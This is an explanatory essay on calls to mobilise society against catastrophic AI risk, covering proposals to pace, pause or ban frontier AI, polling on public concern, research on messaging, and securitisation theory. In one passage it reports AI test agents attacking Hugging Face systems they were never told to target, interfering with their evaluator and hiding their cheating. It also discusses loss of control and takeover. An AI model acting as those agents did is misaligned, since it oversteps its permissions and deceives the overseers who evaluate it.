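# Societal mobilisation against catastrophic risk from advanced AI

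## What mobilisation means and how it came to be proposed for AI

Societal mobilisation means redirecting a society's attention, money, labour and law towards one goal, beyond what ordinary politics and markets would do. War is the usual example. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and company heads have called for such an effort against catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, though they seldom call it mobilisation. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to using the term in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he sets out to draft a "battle plan" and describes the arrival of powerful AI as a test of the human species.

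Ordinary regulation is more modest than mobilisation. A transport ministry can require crash tests, but carmakers still decide how many cars to build and how quickly to improve them. Research funding is narrower still, since it pays specialists to look for a technical answer and requires little of anyone else. Mobilisation would change the direction or speed of the whole activity and place demands on people who aren't involved in it. The difference is one of degree, because a testing law can be part of a mobilisation if governments, companies and the public commit much else to the same goal.

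One reason to want more than regulation is that AI advances quickly while political institutions act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that within four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

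Proposals for AI combine coordination, sacrifice and institution-building in very different proportions. Coordination means that parties do together what each has reason not to do alone. Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, summarised in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Sacrifice means giving up something of value for the goal. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, demanded a great deal of it. He wanted to shut down every large cluster of the chips used to train AI, and would have given up even AI for biology if exempting it complicated matters. Institution-building means creating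 public bodies to continue the effort. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would set up a Cabinet-level agency for AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### The dangers

Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In November 2026 these models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's running commentary on AI, discusses both.

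Loss of control would occur if an AI system pursued aims that its makers did not intend and people could no longer stop or correct it. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* why this is conceivable. Engineers do not write a large language model line by line. They arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts those numbers as it processes trillions of words. Nobody can tell from these numbers how the model will behave. Such a system can also have goals in a mundane sense, as when a chess program protects its queen as if it wanted to win. The research problem of making an AI system's goals fit human intentions is called alignment.

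Mass-casualty misuse needs no such independence, because people do the harm, for instance by using AI to develop a biological weapon or to attack the computers that run a power grid. Writers who are sceptical of rogue AI often accept this danger. For example, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, doubts that AI has motives of its own but holds that software can do terrible damage without any.

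Another concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Each generation could speed up work on the next, until neither safety researchers nor legislators could keep up. This would mainly make the other two harms harder to prevent. The feared end point is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks, though definitions vary widely. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, as Kraus quotes them, describe both a machine that beats every human at almost every mental task and one "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much higher bar. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, has warned of systems a thousand times more capable than humans in every field.

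### Pacing, a pause and a ban

Pacing means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. The term became popular through Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, who promises that progress "will still seem fast". Companies would keep training models but take more time to test them, and outside evaluators with employee-level access would check that they did. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. Supporters of pacing can still disagree about what it involves. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reports in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step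 Plan*. Withholding capabilities would slow product releases but do nothing about a dangerous model inside a company.

A pause is a temporary stop to frontier development that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. A pause with a set end date can expire before any problem has been solved, while a conditional pause can continue for as long as nobody can show that its conditions hold. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a conditional pause that lasts until alignment and security are in a much better state.

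A ban on superintelligence has no planned end. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips worldwide and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they argue that leaders who expected to die from the technology would sincerely keep to such a treaty, but that it would still need monitoring and enforcement for the rest. Although a ban would nominally leave existing chatbots alone, it could restrict systems far less capable than superintelligence, because Yudkowsky's 2023 version caps the computing power anyone may use for training, and he would lower the cap as training methods become more efficient. Campaigners also combine bans with pauses. The bill by Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence and, separately, pause advanced AI until federal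 safety rules exist.

### From an open letter to mainstream politics

The first of these demands to attract wide attention was for a pause. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, since alignment might take decades. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others thought it sensationalist and a distraction from harms that AI was already doing. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No pause followed, and a year later the Institute observed that companies had instead put vast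 sums into training still larger models.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement committed nobody to any action, which probably explains why people warning about the technology and people racing to build it could both sign. Sceptics suspected that signing it was public relations.

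In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares brought the demand for a ban to a general audience with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, endorsed the book and called on governments to act collectively.

Events in 2026 made the subject concrete in a way that books could not. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Outlook India reports that the agents attacked systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. An article in Breakthrough Journal adds that the agents covered up their cheating. It finds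 little sign that they acted of their own volition, but does not treat that as reassuring. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the incident as the most prominent of many AI hacks in those months, and leaves open whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or negligence.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei's essay on pacing followed days later, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls it odd that a junior researcher set this off with claims others had made for years, and suggests that unease had been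 growing and his posts may have been enough to trigger a reaction.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China, as Alberto recounts. The debate continued in November, when Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that society should not accept a handover to AI. Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by renewing calls for a pause and a ban. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had said nothing about Meta itself slowing down, Common Dreams reports.

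### Is the risk real, and is it near?

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people in this debate often treat as one: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI; this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans; and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim involves both a direction and a speed, so one can accept that AI is heading that way, as Williams does, and still doubt that it will get there in a few years.

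The newest case for speed dates from November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration by that month below 4%, and they cannot yet say with confidence why it was wrong, so the new date is uncertain too. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below one half and worries that some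 people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known opponents of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish the invention of a method from its spread through society. They argue that the spread is slow, especially where safety is at stake, because firms, habits and laws also have to change, and they therefore prefer resilience to drastic restraint. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that the spread is slow and that people could control a superintelligence without aligning it.

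Even if advanced AI arrives quickly, it need not cause a catastrophe. Kraus finds that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what will happen before one exists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods tested on weak systems may fail on the first system strong enough to kill everyone, when there is no second try. Kraus replies that they never show why the divide between weak and strong systems should be so sharp. If it is less sharp, each generation of AI could help align the next, and cheap models could monitor stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. No experiment has settled this, and Kraus adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

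Other sceptics reject the question as posed. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and instead fears the people who control AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, likewise worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill. The linguist Emily Bender objects that news media treat industry insiders as the only experts.

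Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The table draws on Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and, for an older study, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

| Who | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | extinction | next decade | above 10% |
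| Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | extinction | next decade | above 50% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | extinction, unless humanity changes course | next century | 99.9% |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | catastrophe or extinction | next several decades | 15% |
| AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | death of about a tenth of humanity | by 2030 | below 0.5% |
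| The same | the same | by 2050 | below 5% |
| Older study of 89 superforecasters and other experts | extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |

The rows measure different things, and some of the people listed work on AI safety because they already thought the risk was high. Estimates can also change when they are reported, as when The Irish Times turned Hubinger's "within the next decade" into a deadline of 2030. Hinton called Hubinger's 10% "not unreasonable" but said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

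Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that even a careful estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is a guess, because there are neither past cases nor a theory to base it on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes them an explanation, especially when the burdens fall unevenly. They also concede that concrete evidence of such a risk may arrive too late to act on.

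## Public concern about AI and the messages that change it

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Coxon had resigned and Amodei had published his essay on pacing only weeks earlier, so the people polled in September had just heard a lot about extinction.

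People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it halted. Politico commissioned a poll from the research firm Public First, which surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% considered AI advanced enough for now and wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted to continue developing stronger models for their benefits to humanity, and 22% did not know. Results were similar in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with support for a pause between 45% and 51% across the six countries, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the poll.

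In the United States, 64% of AP-NORC's sample thought AI was moving too fast, while 48% of Public First's sample in the Politico poll favoured a pause. The "don't know" answer probably accounts for much of this difference. More than a fifth of Public First's sample did not know, whereas almost everyone in AP-NORC's sample picked one of the three answers. Among the Americans in the Politico poll who gave an opinion, 61% favoured a pause.

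CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI altogether and respondents generally preferred to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. The country can do both only if China slows down as well. When AP-NORC presented competing with China as one of several possible priorities for the government, slightly fewer than half called it highly important. It seems that people readily agree that their country should stay ahead, but that many care less about this when they also have jobs and safety to think about.

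An older poll found much more support for a ban on superintelligence, the subject of the Sanders and Casar bill, than CBS News's "very few" would suggest. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, and 63% of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. YouGov also did the fieldwork for CBS News, so the choice of pollster is unlikely to explain the difference. The questions explain it, because CBS News asked about AI as a whole, which includes the tools people use at work and the hope of new medical treatments, while the institute asked about a machine smarter than humans, which nobody yet uses or would miss. A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing which of these to ask about. The surveys are also three eventful years apart, so the 63%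 is a poor guide to opinion on the present bill.

Combining poll answers can change the impression they give as much as the wording of the questions can. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze combined the three groups and reported that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. It would be equally fair to report that only 37% see more than a moderate risk. Across the six countries, an average of 12% expected near-certain destruction, according to Irtafax, and in each country between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. Few respondents can have worked out an estimate, and "moderate" may mean one chance in a hundred to one person and one in three to another.

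Repeating the same question over the years avoids some of these difficulties. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this outcome in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a separate poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. It is unclear why concern has not risen among conservatives, though Trump's opposition to a slowdown may be one reason.

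Worry is also largely a Western phenomenon, and it is growing there. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* indicates this for Britain. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports on a survey of 37 countries, in which optimism about AI outweighs concern overall. Anyone hoping for a worldwide effort should therefore be careful about generalising from American figures.

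Respondents to the CBS News poll tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). In June 2025, 42% believed that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed that they did.

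### Why a worried majority may not act

Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, as distinct from their opinion on it. A senator who ignores the 64% takes little risk if those people base their vote on petrol prices. Drawing on research on policymaking, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions determine the outcome more than voters do when an issue has low salience, and they expect this to favour the technology lobby.

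Several surveys conducted before the American midterm elections of November 2026 can be compared. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. Pew's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) asked 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October how concerned they were about various parts of the economy. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring to predict which three issues would matter most to voters.

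| Question | Who answered | AI | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it very important to your vote? | Registered voters (Pew Research Center) | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| Are you very concerned about it? | Adults (Pew Research Center) | 50%, for AI's role in the economy | Petrol and energy prices, 74% |
| Will it be among voters' top three issues? | Senior congressional staff (Punchbowl News) | 6%, for AI and data centres | Inflation and the cost of living, 93% |

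AI came eleventh of the 16 issues in the first of these surveys, just behind gun policy. The 44% is a generous measure, because voters could call as many issues as they liked very important. When CBS News (2026) had voters pick a single issue in its exit poll, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. The 6%, by contrast, measures what the people who advise members of Congress believe about the public. They made that guess before the Hugging Face break-in, so it may be out of date, but a legislator who relied on such advice would not have spent much time on AI.

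Data centres already affect how voters see politicians. Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, including 43% who dislike such leaders a lot. Only 8% like them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, those who dislike these leaders outnumber those who like them by about three to one. Voters can oppose a data centre as a large local building without having any view on superintelligence.

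Job loss is near in the same sense, though only a minority of American workers fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs in general.

The salience of an issue can change greatly. *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (GZERO Media, 2026) cites Gallup polls in which 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fewer than 1% did in August 2026. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, centres its advice to worried citizens on salience. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more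 careful development but do not yet care about it enough. It believes the American government would have to treat AI risk as the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third, to stop a race towards superintelligence. According to the polls in the table, the country is far from this.

More attention to AI would not necessarily bring more support for laws, either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which survey answers depend on which others, and finds that awareness of AI did not directly lead to support for regulation. Support was more closely related to trust, perceived risk and whether people thought existing rules went far enough. Some people also think they can do nothing about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up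 the film *Terminator*. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

### Extinction, present harms and war metaphors

Theusch worried about both extinction and the harm AI already does. Critics such as Gebru have long suspected that talk of extinction distracts people from that existing harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then compared how worried the groups were. The catastrophic headlines increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

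The experiment is large, and its preregistered plan makes it hard to pick out flattering results afterwards. It is evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes readers worry less about others. But it tested only a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Newspapers and parliaments also have limited space and time, so talk of extinction could still push present harms off their agendas even if readers remain worried about those harms.

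The choice of metaphor can also change how urgent a danger seems. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change* (2017), Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau gave about 3,000 Americans a short article on cutting carbon emissions, which described the effort as a war for some readers and as a race for others. Those who read about a war saw climate change as more urgent and more dangerous, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. Readers answered just after finishing the article, so the study doesn't show whether they acted on what they said. The result may also not carry over to AI, where "race" usually means a contest with China or a rival company, which is a reason to speed up, rather than a shared effort against time.

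### Should campaigners talk about extinction or about nearer harms?

If worry about extinction is widespread but shallow, campaigners might do better to focus on concerns closer to people's daily lives. Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for this in a joint paper from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They share the fear of extinction but think campaigns should not lead with it, and they point out that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement by late 2025. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of the teenager Adam Raine's suicide and the resulting lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot.

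They name three psychological barriers. The first is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by clinging to their existing views and rejecting the message. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then lose it. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. People with this bias will find recursive self-improvement far-fetched, because its danger lies in the speed of the later steps. The third is that people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, but the pictures people have of a takeover come from films, which make the danger look like a matter for superheroes.

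In the same paper, Trippenbach and colleagues report testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. Jobs came first, and children also did very well, with little difference between the three messages. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

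This result shows which sentences Americans preferred in October 2025, but it is weaker evidence about mobilisation. In a forced choice some theme has to come last, even if all six would persuade people, and a score of zero means only that people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst. The test had no comparison group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages persuaded anyone, or by how much. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not observe anyone doing either. There were also only three messages per theme, so a single one could shift a theme's score. Without one unpopular sentence about AI as a therapist, the mental health theme would have scored around zero.

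A more awkward problem for the recommendation is that focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which did best in the test, may therefore lead people to retrain rather than act politically. Messages about children are more promising here because people usually accept that the state should protect children.

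The three barriers are inferences from other research, because the test did not measure anxiety about death or how well participants understood doubling. A simpler explanation would also fit the result. People seldom find a warning compelling if they don't believe it, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that polls showed most people considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of nuclear war and, by their account, influenced public opinion and policy. They reply that many viewers had personal memories of the Second World War. This might explain why viewers could relate to the film, but it hardly explains why they did not turn away from a film with so much death.

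The final step of the argument has the least evidence behind it. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, states that mobilisation around everyday concerns can create demand for "structural measures" against AI risks, and so create the conditions for successful regulation. But a law on chatbots for children is far from a law on frontier AI, and the researchers offer no data on whether people who support the first would go on to support the second.

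Miotti, Amadori and Alfour lead ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, they argue that vague dislike of AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful. They expect governments to look for half-measures at every stage, because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and they think only people who understand that their survival depends on the ban will keep up the pressure. A general sense that AI is unpleasant would produce weak laws that do not restrict the development of superintelligence. Anger over data centres could lead to this result, because a company can satisfy the neighbours by building elsewhere and train the same model there.

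Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, adds that people notice when someone argues for a cause they privately consider secondary. The arguments come out slightly wrong, and listeners conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. He also thinks there may be too little time to lead the public from small dangers to large ones over many years. He accepts that the issues overlap and that campaigners can use the overlap to build support. His charge of dishonesty applies to people who hide what they fear most, not to a trade union that campaigns about jobs because it cares about jobs.

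Soares and ControlAI rely heavily on their own meetings with politicians. ControlAI has met lawmakers over 300 times, and Miotti and colleagues report that in most cases nobody had explained the risk of extinction to them before, and that one honest conversation was often enough to persuade them. Soares recalls dinners at which others raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of superintelligence. These stories show that such conversations are possible. But politicians who agree to a meeting are not typical of politicians, let alone of voters, and Soares and ControlAI are judging the success of their own work.

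*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small study in which 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and two-sided discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard University in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

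The attendees had chosen to come, and people who avoid thinking about death presumably stayed away. There was no comparison group or later survey, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the arguments or whether it lasted. Still, the newcomers' views shifted most, which suggests that talk of extinction doesn't simply repel people who are new to it. Attendees also had a whole event to take in the argument, while participants in the message test had only a sentence or so. Extinction may work better as a subject for long discussion than as a short message.

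The polls of September 2026 count somewhat against the claim that the public cannot take extinction seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing concern about it when they wrote, but less than a year later the share of liberals who worried about it was 19 points higher than in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in may have caused part of this rise, though, and it was a present harm as well as a warning about future ones. The polls also raise doubts about ControlAI's argument. Miotti and colleagues expect the issue to remain non-partisan because extinction would kill everyone regardless of party, but conservatives' concern has not grown.

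80,000 Hours advises people who fear extinction or AI-assisted bioweapons to name these dangers when they write to politicians, so that the office does not file their letters with general complaints about AI. This is sensible for people who are already convinced, but it does not show what would convince others.

The evidence so far favours messages about jobs and children for winning a stranger's attention. There is no evidence that this attention then leads to support for restricting frontier AI, which is the more important question for anyone worried about catastrophe. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read about extinction, about jobs and children, about both, or about something unrelated, in texts of equal length written with equal care. Some weeks later, they would ask everyone to name the country's most important problem and offer them a real chance to write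 to their representative. They would also ask which laws people would support even at some personal sacrifice, including laws on chatbots and retraining as well as limits on frontier AI. Soares and ControlAI should expect readers of the jobs and children messages to support only the laws on chatbots and retraining. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, those readers would write more letters than the others and also support limits on frontier AI, while many readers of the extinction message would have stopped thinking about it.

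Politics will soon provide a rougher test of the idea that grievances about nearer problems lead to concern about the larger danger. Data centres were a prominent issue in major races ahead of the midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the Sanders and Casar bill is before Congress. If members who campaigned against data centres are no more willing than their colleagues to restrict superintelligence, the idea will look much weaker.

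## How the language of emergency, war and race acts on governments

Governments sometimes do within weeks what years of campaigning failed to achieve, usually after leaders and voters accept that survival is at stake. Political scientists use the term securitisation for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998), gives the standard account.

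A speaker with some authority warns that something people value will not survive unless they act in time. Buzan and his co-authors call the valued thing the referent object. It is usually a state, but it can be a religion or the natural environment. The warning achieves little until an audience accepts it, and which audience matters depends on what the speaker needs, such as votes in parliament or the patience of the public. If that audience accepts it, leaders can take measures that people would not normally tolerate. Within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised military force, and within seven weeks it passed a law that greatly widened surveillance.

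People can accept a false alarm or ignore a true one, so their response does not show whether the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep an issue in ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and courts can object, and did not regard securitisation as an achievement. Their theory is vague about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a threat. It may also overstate the influence of speeches, because military and commercial interests can push a government in the same direction.

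### Why states seldom mobilise for humanity

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied what happens when the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that no world body can speak and act for humanity's security, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders can see a dangerous technology as a threat to everyone, which gives rivals a reason to act together, or as something a rival might use against them. When the second view prevails, fear of the other side outweighs fear of the technology. Sears thought the result depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence over the state, and what leaders believed about the threat.

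He examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI since 2014. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", and proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. Biological weapons were easier to give up because generals had little use for them, and President Nixon had already renounced America's in 1969. The convention banned them, though the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme afterwards. AI promises great military and economic advantages, so it looks more like atomic energy.

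Three cases, one of them unfinished, are few for a theory with three explanatory variables. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that scholars have neglected failed attempts in general and explained them ad hoc. Disagreement about the danger may also matter. Matthew Rendall, whose *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears, points out in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that when the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. Estimates of the risk from AI differ at least as much.

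Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that putting one's own country first undermines even national security, because no state can survive the collapse of civilisation. But Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which a state that cares only about its own survival would still risk building superintelligence. In the example, the United States could build one now and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally disastrous whether China controls it or not. Building then carries a 10% chance of disaster and waiting a 20% chance, so the United States builds. If China were just as good at controlling its system, waiting would be safer for humanity, with only a 2% chance that a superintelligence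 escaped control, compared with 10% if the United States built one.

### The race against China

Anyone who believes that superintelligence could defeat every army on Earth can conclude that nobody should build it, or that their own country must build it first. The same claim can therefore support mobilisation against the technology or against a rival country.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match the best people at every kind of mental work. A month later Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet influenced American policy much, and that most people in Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, a different aim from acquiring AGI. Official language has since moved towards the commission's.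 The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order instructs the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform for training scientific AI models and having AI agents test hypotheses. Its priorities include nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials. The order reuses the commission's historical comparison for a much narrower programme, which does not have AGI as a goal. An executive order also cannot provide new money.

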